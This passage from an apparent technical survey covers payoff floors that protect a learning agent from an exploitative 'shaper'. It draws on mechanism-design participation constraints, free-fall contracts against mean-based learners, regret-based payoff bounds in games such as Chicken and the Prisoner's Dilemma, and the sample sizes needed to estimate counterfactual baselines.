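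The onward floor also needs a baseline for a learner that is partway through. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) treats exit as permanent, so an agent that rejects the arrangement once receives its outside option from then on. The value of leaving for a learner may already reflect what the shaper has taught it, so the safer comparison is again with an unshaped trial over the same remaining rounds.

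### The same choice in mechanism design

Economists have faced this choice for decades in mechanism design, which studies how to set rules, such as those of an auction, for participants who have private information and their own aims. They usually classify participation constraints by what the participant knows when the constraint applies. An *ex ante* constraint applies before the participant knows its own circumstances. An *interim* constraint applies once it knows them but not what others will do or what will happen later. An *ex post* constraint applies once everything is known.

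In the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design*, an interim constraint allows a participant to end up worse off from taking part, though not in expectation. An ex post constraint rules this out, except when the loss comes from the mechanism's own random choices, because the chapter's definition still averages over those.

*Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) illustrates the difference between interim and ex post constraints with an executive who will need a flight next week only if a meeting goes ahead. The airline offers the ticket today at the executive's average valuation. The executive breaks even on average, so the offer satisfies an interim constraint, but it isn't ex post rational because the executive loses money whenever the meeting falls through. The paper also points out that consumer law sometimes imposes the stronger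 ex post condition. A 2011 European Union law gives online shoppers a right of free return, which protects people who can't judge a product before it arrives.

These labels concern information, while the four floors above concern rounds. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) names its constraints by timing. *Overall individual rationality* requires $u_A(\emptyset)\ge 0$, where $u_A(\emptyset)$ is the agent's expected total before anything has happened. *Dynamic individual rationality* requires $u_A(h,s)\ge 0$ for every history $h$ and current state $s$, where $u_A(h,s)$ is the expected total from that point on. With a baseline of zero, these are the whole-trial and onward floors, respectively.

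Ashlagi and colleagues instead require a non-negative payoff in every period. They note that this also keeps the participant's total so far from going negative, so their condition implies the to-date floor. They contrast this requirement with earlier work that looked only at expected payoffs from future rounds.

The same name can refer to different floors, so a designer is safer writing out the formula. In *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2016), "ex-post" individual rationality means that a buyer's total over the whole run is non-negative whatever happens. Ashlagi and colleagues use the same term for a condition on each period. *On the Competition Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2017) uses "ex-ante" for the onward condition, although the buyer by then knows its current valuation. Zhang and Zhu (2023) reduce this ambiguity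 in *A Dynamic Adverse Selection Multiagent Model with Off-Menu Actions* by separating constraints that apply once from those that apply in every period.

| Floor | Closest participation constraint | Losses it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | Overall individual rationality (Zhang and Conitzer); ex post if it holds for every possible run (Mirrokni and colleagues) | Any that gains elsewhere in the trial cover |
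| To date | No common name; follows from the every-round condition of Ashlagi and colleagues | Late losses, up to what the learner has already gained |
| Onward | Dynamic individual rationality (Zhang and Conitzer); periodic interim (Zhang and Zhu) | Early losses that later gains will cover |
| Every round | Ex post in the sense of Ashlagi and colleagues; stage-wise (Mirrokni and colleagues) | Only bad luck within a round |

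A stricter floor also makes the best mechanism harder to compute. Zhang and Conitzer find it with a linear program. Overall individual rationality adds one inequality to the program, while dynamic individual rationality adds one for each history-state pair. With two states, two actions and ten rounds, dynamic individual rationality adds 699,050 inequalities, and each additional round roughly quadruples that number.

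### A contract with a learner

We can calculate what each floor costs in a small example. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a *principal* who repeatedly hires an *agent* and can change the terms at any time. The agent learns from experience which level of effort pays best. The principal knows this and plans around it, which makes the principal the shaper and the agent the learner.

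In each round the learner chooses one of three actions. Idling costs it nothing and never succeeds. Moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, while full effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds. A success is worth 1 to the principal, who sees only the outcome and pays the learner $\alpha$ for each success. The learner's expected payoffs from idling, moderate effort and full effort are therefore

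$$0,\qquad \tfrac{\alpha}{2}-\tfrac16,\qquad \alpha-\tfrac12$$

Moderate effort becomes better than idling when $\alpha$ passes 1/3, and full effort becomes better than moderate effort when it passes 2/3. A principal who must offer the same rate forever does best with a rate just above one of these thresholds. At 1/3, the learner succeeds half the time and the principal keeps 2/3 of each success. At 2/3, the learner always succeeds and the principal keeps 1/3. The principal therefore earns 1/3 per round on average at either rate, while the learner earns 0 at the lower rate and 1/6 at the higher one.

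The learner in this model is *mean-based*, meaning it rarely plays an action whose past record is clearly behind the best. Let $\sigma_i^t$ be the total that action $i$ would have earned if played in every round before $t$. If $\sigma_i^t$ is more than $\gamma N$ below another action's total, the learner plays $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$, which shrinks to zero as the trial gets longer. Some standard learning algorithms work this way, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with better records. Such a learner responds to the average of everything the principal has offered, so a pay cut affects its behaviour only after a delay.

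The principal can profit from that delay. Suppose it pays just over 2/3 per success for a share $s$ of the rounds and nothing afterwards. While the pay lasts, the learner works at full effort and earns 1/6 per round. When the pay stops, full effort and moderate effort both have totals of about $sN/6$, and idling has 0. Full effort now loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so the learner soon drops to moderate effort. It stays there until the total for moderate effort has fallen to zero, which takes another $sN$ rounds. If $s$ is at least 1/2, the trial ends before then. Ignoring small amounts that vanish as the trial gets longer, the averages per round are

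$$\text{learner: } \frac{s}{6}-\frac{1-s}{6}=\frac{2s-1}{6},\qquad \text{principal: } \frac{s}{3}+\frac{1-s}{2}=\frac12-\frac{s}{6}$$

The principal earns more in the unpaid rounds than in the paid ones, because half a success for free is worth more to it than a whole success at a price of 2/3. It therefore wants $s$ to be small, but not below 1/2, because then the learner would start idling before the end and the principal would average only $5s/6$.

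| Contract | Learner | Principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rate of 2/3 for half the rounds, then nothing | 0 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| Rate of 2/3 for three quarters of the rounds, then nothing | 1/12 | 3/8 | 11/24 |
| Fixed rate of 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At $s=1/2$ the principal earns 5/12, a quarter more than under either fixed contract. Whether the learner's payoff breaches a whole-trial floor depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the principal's best fixed contract, the designer must choose between two, because the principal earns the same under both. The learner has lost nothing relative to the 1/3 rate, but it has lost everything it would have earned at the 2/3 rate.

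The tie comes from these particular numbers, but breaking it doesn't make the problem easier. If the cost of full effort were very slightly lower, the higher rate would be the only best fixed contract and the baseline would be almost 1/6. If the cost were very slightly higher, the baseline would be 0. A tiny error in estimating the learner's costs can therefore move this kind of floor across its whole range.

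Suppose instead that the designer simply sets the floor at $f$ per round, somewhere between 0 and 1/6. The learner's average reaches $f$ when $s=\tfrac12+3f$, and the principal's average is then

$$\frac{5}{12}-\frac{f}{2}$$

Within this family of contracts, raising the learner's guaranteed payoff by one point lowers the principal's payoff by half a point. The other half comes from extra output, since the learner spends more of the trial at full effort. A designer who gives the two fixed contracts equal weight would set $f=1/12$, which requires pay for three quarters of the rounds and leaves the principal with 3/8. Both sides then do better than under the fixed rate of 1/3. At $f=1/6$, the principal must pay in every round and gains nothing from changing its terms over time.

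### Which floors the contract meets

If the baseline is idling, with a payoff of 0, the two-stage contract meets the whole-trial floor for every $s \ge 1/2$, with equality at $s=1/2$. It also meets the to-date floor, because the learner's running total rises to $sN/6$ while the pay lasts, then falls by 1/6 per round to $(2s-1)N/6$, which is never negative for these values of $s$. The contract also meets both floors when the baseline is 1/12 per round and $s=3/4$. The learner is then $N/16$ ahead of the baseline when the pay stops, and this lead falls to zero by the last round.

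The onward floor fails well before the switch, because the coming losses outweigh the gains from the paid rounds that remain. At the switch, the learner still has $(1-s)N$ rounds to play and will lose 1/6 in each, for a total loss of $N/12$ if $s=1/2$. With $s=3/4$, the onward floor fails halfway through the trial, when the learner still has a quarter of the trial's rounds to play at good pay. With $s=1/2$, it fails almost at once. The every-round floor fails only when the pay stops.

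A principal could meet all four floors by cutting the rate to 1/3 instead of zero. Moderate effort would then break even. But the principal would earn 1/3 per round in both stages, the same as under a fixed contract.

None of the individual offers looks abusive. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) states the usual rule that agents should reject contracts with a negative expected return, but even an offer of no pay passes this test, because an agent that responds correctly will idle and lose nothing. Contract theorists also commonly require *limited liability*, meaning that payments may flow only from principal to agent. The two-stage contract satisfies that too. The learner loses because it is slow to change its behaviour, and a check on each offer would miss the loss. (Zhang and Zhu link the same term, limited liability, to a non-negative payoff in every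 round, which this contract does not provide.)

Mirrokni and colleagues prove that, in mechanism design, a seller can turn a whole-trial floor into an every-round floor without changing the sales or the total revenue. If a buyer's total payoff is never negative, the seller can retime the payments so that the buyer doesn't lose in any single stage either. In the extreme version, the buyer pays its full bid every time and gets the excess back at the end. The proof relies on a buyer who plans over the whole run and cares only about the total.

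The timing of pay drives a mean-based learner's behaviour, so the same repair backfires. If the principal spread the payments of the contract with $s=1/2$ so that each round just covered the cost of effort, it would pay 1/2 per success in the first half and 1/3 in the second, for the same planned total. But at a rate of 1/2, full effort earns the learner nothing and moderate effort earns it 1/12. The learner would choose moderate effort from the start, and the principal's average would fall from 5/12 to 7/24, less than under a fixed contract.

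All of these comparisons use expected payoffs. A designer who applied the every-round floor to actual payoffs would find violations in ordinary contracts. At a fixed rate of 1/3, for example, a learner who makes moderate effort fails half the time and then has a payoff of −1/6. To prevent this, the principal would have to pay for effort as well as success, which it can't do because it doesn't observe effort.

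### What the learner takes away from the trial

A learner keeps its habits when the trial ends, so all four floors can hold while the learner leaves in a worse position than it would otherwise have been in. One remedy is to follow the learner for $M$ more rounds in some specified setting and require

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=N+1}^{N+M} g_t\Big]\ge 0$$

where the baseline is now what an unshaped learner would earn in the same setting. A designer could add this sum to the whole-trial total instead, but gains during the trial could then pay for lasting damage.

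If a mean-based learner carries its running totals into its next job, that damage is easy to calculate. After the contract with $s=1/2$, the totals are about 0 for idling and moderate effort and $-N/6$ for full effort. Suppose the learner now works for itself and keeps the whole value of each success. Full effort would earn it 1/2 per round and moderate effort 1/3. The total for full effort starts $N/6$ behind and catches up by 1/6 per round, so the learner works at moderate effort for another $N$ rounds, as long as the trial lasted. By then it has earned $N/6$ less than a learner with no history, which would have settled on full effort almost immediately. A follow-up lasting a tenth as long as the trial would detect only a tenth of this loss.

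The opposite error is also possible. With $s=3/4$, a learner making moderate effort ends the trial with a total of $N/12$. If the next setting offers no pay, the learner keeps working for another $N/2$ rounds, losing 1/6 in each. It loses $N/12$ in all, its entire gain from the trial.

Whether the shaper is to blame again depends on the baseline. A learner on a fixed rate of 1/3 finishes with the same totals as one on the contract with $s=1/2$, because the average rate over the trial is the same. The shaped learner is therefore no worse off than that one, but it is $N/6$ worse off in self-employment than a learner that had been on a fixed rate of 2/3, for which full effort has as good a record as moderate effort. Learners that discount old experience would recover sooner in both cases.

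### When both sides gain, and when the end is uncertain

Guruganesh and colleagues call the two-stage contract a *free-fall contract* and prove that, when the principal pays a share of the reward, no other sequence of rates earns the principal more against a mean-based learner. Their proof rewrites an arbitrary sequence step by step without reducing the principal's profit. When the learner takes the same action throughout two neighbouring stretches of rounds, the principal can pay the average rate across both. When the learner is indifferent between two actions, a tiny raise secures the more productive one. Repeating these changes produces a sequence in which effort only falls. The principal can then move any pay left in the later rounds into the opening stage. The result doesn't extend to every kind of contract. In one instance with four outcomes, the best free-fall contract earns the principal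 at most 0.753 per round, while a more complicated contract earns at least 0.764.

In the three-action example, the principal's best contract leaves the learner with nothing. But Guruganesh and colleagues also prove that in some games the principal's best dynamic contract gives both sides more than the best fixed contract does. With $n$ actions, total welfare can grow by a factor proportional to $n$ and the learner's payoff by a factor proportional to $\log n$. The result still holds if the rewards change slightly.

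In their construction, action $i$ produces a reward of $2^i$, and the action that costs nothing produces 2. The costs are set so that the principal earns 1 from any action it secures with a fixed contract, while the learner earns $(1+i)/2$. A tiny change in the rewards then makes the contract for action 2 the principal's best fixed contract, and the learner earns 1.5 under it.

With ten actions, their formulas imply that the principal should secure action 10 for about 88% of the rounds and then pay nothing. The learner then drops through the lower actions and reaches action 3 by the end. The learner averages 2 per round instead of 1.5, and the principal averages about 4.1 instead of 1. With only nine actions, the principal does better by keeping pay at zero for longer, and the learner's average returns to 1.5. So the learner's gain is a by-product here as well. Guruganesh and colleagues say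 that in many games the learner ends up worse off.

The ten-action contract complicates the case for strict floors. It leaves the learner better off over the whole trial, but after the pay stops, the learner exerts effort in every remaining round for no return. An onward floor with idling as its baseline would therefore forbid the contract. The gain also requires a naive learner, since against a no-swap-regret learner the principal could do no better than the best fixed contract.

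All these strategies require the principal to know when the trial will end. In the three-action example with $s=1/2$, suppose the trial runs a quarter longer than the principal expected and the pay stays at zero. The learner idles through the extra rounds, and the principal's average drops from 5/12 to 1/3, which eliminates its advantage over a fixed contract. If the trial stops at the halfway point, the principal has also gained nothing over a fixed contract, and the learner keeps everything it has earned.

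Guruganesh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the principal knows only that the trial will last somewhere between $T$ and $\gamma T$ rounds, and wants to be ahead of the best fixed contract by a fraction $\varepsilon$ wherever it stops. For any $\varepsilon$ there is a $\gamma$ beyond which no strategy can do this, even one that uses randomness. In the three-action example their bound works out as

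$$\gamma = e^{1/(2\varepsilon)}$$

The principal therefore cannot guarantee a lead of 25% once the longest possible trial is more than about 7.4 times the shortest, or a lead of 10% once it is more than about 148 times the shortest. The true limits may be much lower. But if a dynamic contract can beat the best fixed one when the trial's length is known, the principal can still guarantee some small lead for any finite $\gamma$.

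A designer who controls the length of the trial could use this by keeping the length secret or drawing it at random from a wide range. That would limit what the shaper can extract, but it wouldn't replace a floor, because the theorem bounds the principal's profit and guarantees the learner no minimum payoff. In games like the ten-action one, it could also shrink a gain the learner would have shared.

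## Checking what the learner's own algorithm already secures

Some learning algorithms have a proven limit on their regret, whatever the other player does. If that limit guarantees the learner a long-run payoff at or above its baseline, the designer doesn't need to constrain the shaper. But a learner can have low regret and still get a low payoff, as in Chicken, so the designer has to work out what payoff the limit guarantees.

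### What the shaper can gain

Most research on this subject studies how much a shaper can earn from a learner. For two-player games, *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, by Deng, Schneider and Sivan, proves that under mild assumptions a shaper can secure almost its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The shaper commits to its best fixed mix of moves, adjusted very slightly so that the reply it wants is the learner's only best one. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

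Whether the shaper can earn more than this depends on the learner. It sometimes can against mean-based learners, as this game from the paper shows. Each cell gives the shaper's payoff and then the learner's, and 0⁺ is a tiny positive number.

| Shaper's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0⁺ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

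The Stackelberg value is 0. If the shaper plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the shaper loses 2. If the shaper plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays.

A shaper that changes its play can average 1 per round. It plays Top for the first half of the trial, and the learner settles on Left. Then the shaper switches to Bottom. The total for Left soon drops below zero, and the total for Middle, which lost a point in every round of the first half, stays below zero until the very end. Right's total of 0 is then the highest, so the learner plays Right for most of the second half and the shaper collects 2 per round. The learner averages about 0, the same as it would have earned under the shaper's best fixed mix. The shaper's extra gain therefore doesn't push the learner below a fixed-strategy floor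 in this game, although the learner would have earned one more point per round by playing Middle in the second half.

A no-swap-regret learner would not keep playing Right in rounds where Middle was better. The paper proves that against such a learner, the shaper averages at most its Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that shrinks to zero. The same cap holds for any no-regret learner in a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always have the same sum, and for any no-regret learner with only two actions. With two actions, the only additional swap exchanges one for the other. The gain from that swap is the sum of the gains from always playing the first action and always playing the second, so it can't be large if neither of those gains is.

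*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proved that low swap regret is also necessary for the cap. If a learner's swap regret reaches $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a shaper earns $R/2$ more over the trial than its Stackelberg value allows.

These results give the learner a payoff floor only in constant-sum games, where the learner keeps whatever the shaper cannot win. In Chicken, the learner has two actions, so any no-regret learner limits the shaper to at most the shaper's Stackelberg value. But that value is 3, the shaper's highest possible payoff, and the learner gets only 1 when the shaper reaches it. The shaper in ShapeLLM earned 2.98, just under this limit.

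In Matching Pennies the cap is 0, so a no-regret learner would lose nothing in the long run. ShapeLLM's learner lost 0.99 per round. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that by the end of training it lost about equally often on heads and on tails. Always playing heads, or always playing tails, would have earned it about 0, so its regret was about 0.99 per round. Switching every heads to tails and every tails to heads would have turned nearly every loss into a win, so its swap regret was about twice that.

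### The lowest payoff a regret guarantee allows

For other games, the designer needs a bound on the learner's own payoff. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, show how to calculate one with a linear program. Let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the share of rounds in which the shaper plays $i$ and the learner plays $j$. These shares determine both the learner's average payoff and its regret, because neither depends on the order of the rounds. The program looks for the shares that are worst for the learner,

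$$\min_{\varphi}\;\sum_{i,j}\varphi_{ij}\,u_L(i,j)$$

where $u_L(i,j)$ is the learner's payoff, the shares are non-negative and sum to 1, and for every learner action $k$

$$\sum_{i,j}\varphi_{ij}\,u_L(i,j)\;\geq\;\sum_{i,j}\varphi_{ij}\,u_L(i,k)$$

This last condition says that always playing $k$ would not have earned the learner more. For a no-swap-regret learner, the designer replaces it with a separate condition for each pair of actions $j$ and $k$:

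$$\sum_{i}\varphi_{ij}\,u_L(i,j)\;\geq\;\sum_{i}\varphi_{ij}\,u_L(i,k)$$

Brown and colleagues prove that the learner's average payoff cannot stay below the program's minimum as the trial gets longer. If the minimum is at least the baseline, a whole-trial floor needs no further constraint in the long run. They also prove that some pair of algorithms reaches the minimum, so no better bound holds for all no-regret learners. A particular algorithm may still do better.

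In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating in every round, so the condition for $k=\text{defect}$ forces the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates down to zero. When the learner defects, it gets 4 if the shaper cooperates and 1 if the shaper defects, so the minimum is 1. This equals the ordinary-learner baseline of 1.00, so a no-regret learner would need no other protection under that baseline.

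ShapeLLM's learner earned 0.10 in this game. The two players' average payoffs imply that it cooperated in more than 99% of the test rounds, so its regret was about 1 per round, the most the game allows. PPO, the algorithm that trained it, does not guarantee lower regret.

Chicken turns out differently. Swerving pays the learner 2 if the shaper swerves and 1 if it goes straight. If the shaper goes straight in a share $x$ of the rounds, a learner that always swerved would earn

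$$2(1-x)+x = 2-x$$

A no-regret learner must earn at least this much, which is never less than 1. It earns exactly 1 when the shaper always goes straight and the learner always swerves, and it then has no regret because going straight would have earned −5. The minimum is therefore 1 against an ordinary-learner baseline of 2.00. ShapeLLM's shaped learner, at 1.01, did about as badly as a no-regret learner can. (In both games a player can also produce an illegal token, but the penalty is one point below the worst legal payoff, so this option changes neither answer.)

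Both minimums equal the learner's security level. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) prove in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* that this holds for every no-regret learner. Such a learner does at least as well as the best fixed reply to the shaper's average mix of moves, and that reply earns at least the security level whatever the mix. They also prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee more, because in every round the shaper can play the mix that is worst for the learner. In Chicken, no learner can average more than 1 against a shaper that always goes straight, so a floor of 2 has to come from a restriction on the shaper.

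The linear program is more useful when the designer knows something about the shaper, because many such facts can be added as constraints. For example, Brown and colleagues allow for a shaper that has its own regret guarantee. Adding this constraint makes no difference in Chicken, because going straight is the best reply to a learner that swerves, so the shaper, like the learner, already has no regret.

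A condition on the shaper's payoff can raise the learner's minimum much more. In Stag Hunt, the basic program gives a minimum of 1, below the baseline of 1.30, because it allows for a shaper that hunts hare forever. But a competent shaper can earn close to 4 against a no-regret learner by always hunting stag. Adding the condition that the shaper averages at least 3.9 raises the learner's minimum to 3.6. In the worst remaining case, the shaper hunts hare in a tenth of the rounds while the learner hunts stag, which lowers the shaper's payoff by 1 point in each of those rounds and the learner's by 4.

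### Short trials and other gaps

These guarantees describe the long run, and a trial may not last that long. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a bound for exponential weights, another name for multiplicative weights. With $k$ actions, payoffs that span a range $h$, and $n$ rounds, expected regret per round is at most

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $h=4$ and $k=2$. A ShapeLLM trial has 100 rounds, so the bound is about 0.67, and the guaranteed payoff is 0.33 instead of 1. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 would take about 17,700 rounds. The algorithm usually does better than its bound. Against a shaper that always defects, exponential weights at Hartline's suggested learning rate would cooperate in fewer than 30 of the 100 rounds and earn about 0.7. In Chicken, where payoffs span 8 points, the bound doubles. The bound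 also assumes that the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned, which is often unrealistic.

A shaper can deliberately exploit this early period. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies zero-sum games against follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. For a learning rate $\eta$ and $T$ rounds, it constructs shaper strategies that force total regret of at least the order of

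$$\max\{1/\eta,\;\eta T\}$$

which matches the known upper bound up to constant factors. Even with the best learning rate, total regret grows with the square root of the trial's length. The loss per round vanishes, but a learner in Matching Pennies could still finish below an exact floor of 0. The designer can allow a small tolerance or make up the difference at the end.

A learner with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend now or save for later before it knows what is coming. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that no algorithm can then guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves. Low regret is still possible against an opponent whose behaviour doesn't change over time, but a shaper has no reason to keep its behaviour fixed.

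The cap on the shaper's payoff fails more easily than the learner's security level. Mansour and colleagues consider a learner with private information, such as a buyer who knows what an item is worth to it. They give a simple game in which the learner takes the natural approach of running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value that information could take, and the shaper still beats its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round.

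The cap can also fail when the shaper faces several learners. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that the shaper may profit from changing its play over time even if every learner has low swap regret. They construct algorithms that prevent this when all the learners use them. But these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient substitute exists for games in general. Each learner with vanishing regret still keeps its own security level, whatever the others do.

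### When a stronger guarantee costs the learner

Brown and colleagues found a game in which giving the learner the strongest available regret guarantee can lower its payoff. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |

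If both players have no swap regret, the row player's average payoff is 0. If the column player has no swap regret but the row player has only the weaker guarantee of no ordinary regret, the row player's average payoff is between 0 and 1, depending on the algorithms. Weakening its guarantee therefore never lowers the row player's average payoff and sometimes raises it.

This happens because Row 2 never earns more than Row 1 or Row 3, so a no-swap-regret player stops using it wherever another row would earn more. The column player has a reason to choose Column 2 only if Row 2 appears often enough, so it abandons Column 2 once Row 2 is gone. The row player then prefers Row 1 to Row 3, the column player's best reply is Column 1, and the row player earns nothing.

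Even an ordinary no-regret guarantee can lower the learner's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it requires the learner to defect in almost every round. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, their learner earned 2.86. A no-regret learner could not have earned that much, because the shaper's best reply to constant defection is to defect as well, which leaves both players with 1. So the guarantee would have lowered the learner's payoff by 1.86 per round in the modified game, though it would have raised it by 0.90 in the original. This happens because regret is calculated with the shaper's moves held fixed, which leaves out how the learner's choice now affects what the shaper does next.

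Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study this choice of algorithm more generally. In their model, the learner commits to an algorithm knowing its own payoffs but not the shaper's, and the shaper then plays whatever is best for itself. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if the learner does at least as well with it against every shaper and strictly better against some. They prove that no algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm, but that in some games another algorithm dominates multiplicative weights and similar algorithms.

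This is a good argument for no-swap-regret learners, but infinitely many other algorithms are also undominated, including some with high regret. One of the paper's results implies that always going straight is undominated in Chicken. If a shaper with the usual payoffs knows the learner will do this, it swerves, and the learner gets 3, more than its baseline of 2. But if the shaper goes straight anyway, the learner gets −5 every round.

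The paper recommends first deciding which long-run outcomes the learner should make available to a shaper, then building an algorithm that offers them. The designer can start with the outcomes that a no-swap-regret learner allows and add any that would help the learner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious addition is mutual cooperation. The learner would cooperate for as long as the shaper did, and switch permanently to a no-swap-regret algorithm after a small number of defections. In the long run it would still earn at least 1, and it would earn 3 with a shaper that always cooperated. Even the original ShapeLLM shaper would have reason to cooperate, because it would get 3 by doing so and about 1 otherwise. This learner has high regret when cooperation succeeds, but it is safer than ShapeLLM's learner and can earn more than a no-regret one. However, someone has to design it for a particular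 game.

### Letting the learner shape back

A learner that rewards cooperation and punishes defection is influencing the shaper in turn. Weis and colleagues tested whether agents can acquire this ability through training. Their Prisoner's Dilemma lasts 100 rounds. In each round, both players score 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector scores 2 and its partner scores −1. The agents are small recurrent networks that see the whole history of the current game. Each played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents, which had randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents had to work out from play alone which kind of opponent they faced.

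Pairs of learning agents trained in this way ended up cooperating. When the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed opponents, the pairs ended up defecting against each other. The agents had learned to adapt within a game by facing varied, unidentified opponents, and the researchers then examined why this led to cooperation.

A new agent was trained to exploit the frozen agent, which could adapt only within its context. The new agent averaged about 0.9 per round with a method that plans using a learned model of the game, and about 1.25 with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Given the payoffs, a player can average 1.25 only if its partner averages 0.5 or less, so the frozen agent earned well under half as much as the A2C-trained agent.

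Next, the researchers trained two of these exploiting agents against each other. Each agent's attempts at extortion pushed the other towards cooperating, and with the planning method both became cooperative. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

This is encouraging for agents of similar ability, but the experiments give little reason to expect it to protect a much weaker learner. Cooperation emerged when both sides could exert pressure and both kept training. The frozen agent is the closest match to a weak learner, since it could adapt to its opponent but had not learned to shape its opponent's behavior, and it was extorted. Partway through training, the mixed-pool agents also defected often against weaker, fixed opponents that did not retaliate as tit-for-tat does, while becoming more cooperative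 with other learning agents.

Extortion can occur without pushing the learner below the payoff of mutual defection. If the floor is set at that payoff, shaping back may do more to give the learner a fair share of the gains than to keep it above the floor. Weis and colleagues gave all their learning agents networks of the same size, so their results don't show how far one agent can fall behind the other before mutual pressure turns back into one-sided extortion.

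## Estimating what the learner would have earned

A learner either meets the shaper or it doesn't, so nobody can observe its shaped payoff and its baseline in the same trial. More than a single number is missing. If $D^e$ stands for the moves and payoffs of episode $e$, the learner's update is

$$\theta_L^{e+1}=F(\theta_L^{e},D^{e})$$

where $F$ is its learning algorithm. The data $D^e$ depend on both players' policies. With a different opponent in the first episode, the learner would have seen different data and updated to a different policy, which would have changed the data in the second episode too. The designer therefore has to estimate a whole learning path and add up the payoffs along it.

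Pairing the already shaped learner with an ordinary opponent would not recover this path, because the comparison would include the damage already done by shaping, as it does with the stepwise baseline. In ShapeLLM's Prisoner's Dilemma, the floor would start near 0 instead of 1, because the learner would keep cooperating with an opponent that defects.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes what would happen if someone took an action from what would have happened in a case that actually went another way. For a learner, the first is what learners like this one earn on average without the shaper, and the second is what this particular learner would have earned without it. Experiments can estimate the average, and a floor on the expected payoff requires only that. Estimating what one particular learner would have earned usually requires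 further assumptions.

### Copying the learner

If the designer has the learner's code and weights, the simplest method is to copy the learner before the shaper's first move. One copy plays the shaper, and the others play the whole trial under the designer's chosen baseline. The average total payoff of the unshaped copies estimates $U_L^0$.

The copy has to include everything that affects learning, even small details, which can matter a great deal. In Matching Pennies, Garcia Segura and colleagues found that ordinary learners at the usual training settings became predictable instead of mixing heads and tails. To prevent this, the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value and also reduced a training weight.

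The starting policy matters just as much. In the Chicken control experiment, where one player received a count of outcomes, relabelling the other player's moves reversed the result. That player averaged 1.38 with the labels S and G but 3.00 with N and M, because the letters changed how often the untrained language model swerved.

The designer also has to count each trained pair as one observation when estimating the outcome of learning. The 100 test games for each trained ShapeLLM pair all came from the same two learned policies, so the thousand games behind the Chicken baseline provide only ten observations.

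### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe answer when the designer knows only the range of possible payoffs. If $\bar X$ is the average of $n$ independent runs, $\mu$ is the true mean and payoffs span a range $h$, then

$$\Pr\big(|\bar X-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/h^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$, the acceptable chance of a larger error, gives

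$$n=\frac{h^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs span $h=4$ points. Estimating the average payoff per round to within 0.1 at 95% confidence requires $16\times3.69/0.02$, or about 2,950, runs. Chicken's payoffs span 8 points, so it needs four times as many. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for different numbers of runs.

| Independent runs | Payoffs from 0 to 4 | Payoffs from −5 to 3 |
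|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±2.4 | ±4.9 |
| 10 | ±1.7 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±0.54 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±0.17 | ±0.34 |
| 2,950 | ±0.10 | ±0.20 |

If a cautious designer sets the floor at the top of the interval, the floor can exceed the payoff for mutual cooperation. For example, when five Prisoner's Dilemma runs all end at 1.00, the top of the interval is 3.4.

These margins are wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable payoffs that fit in the range. If the designer measures how much payoffs vary between runs, the usual approximation of 1.96 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt n$ is often much tighter. Final payoffs in the Chicken baseline have a standard deviation of about 1, so a margin of 0.1 would take about 385 runs instead of 11,800.

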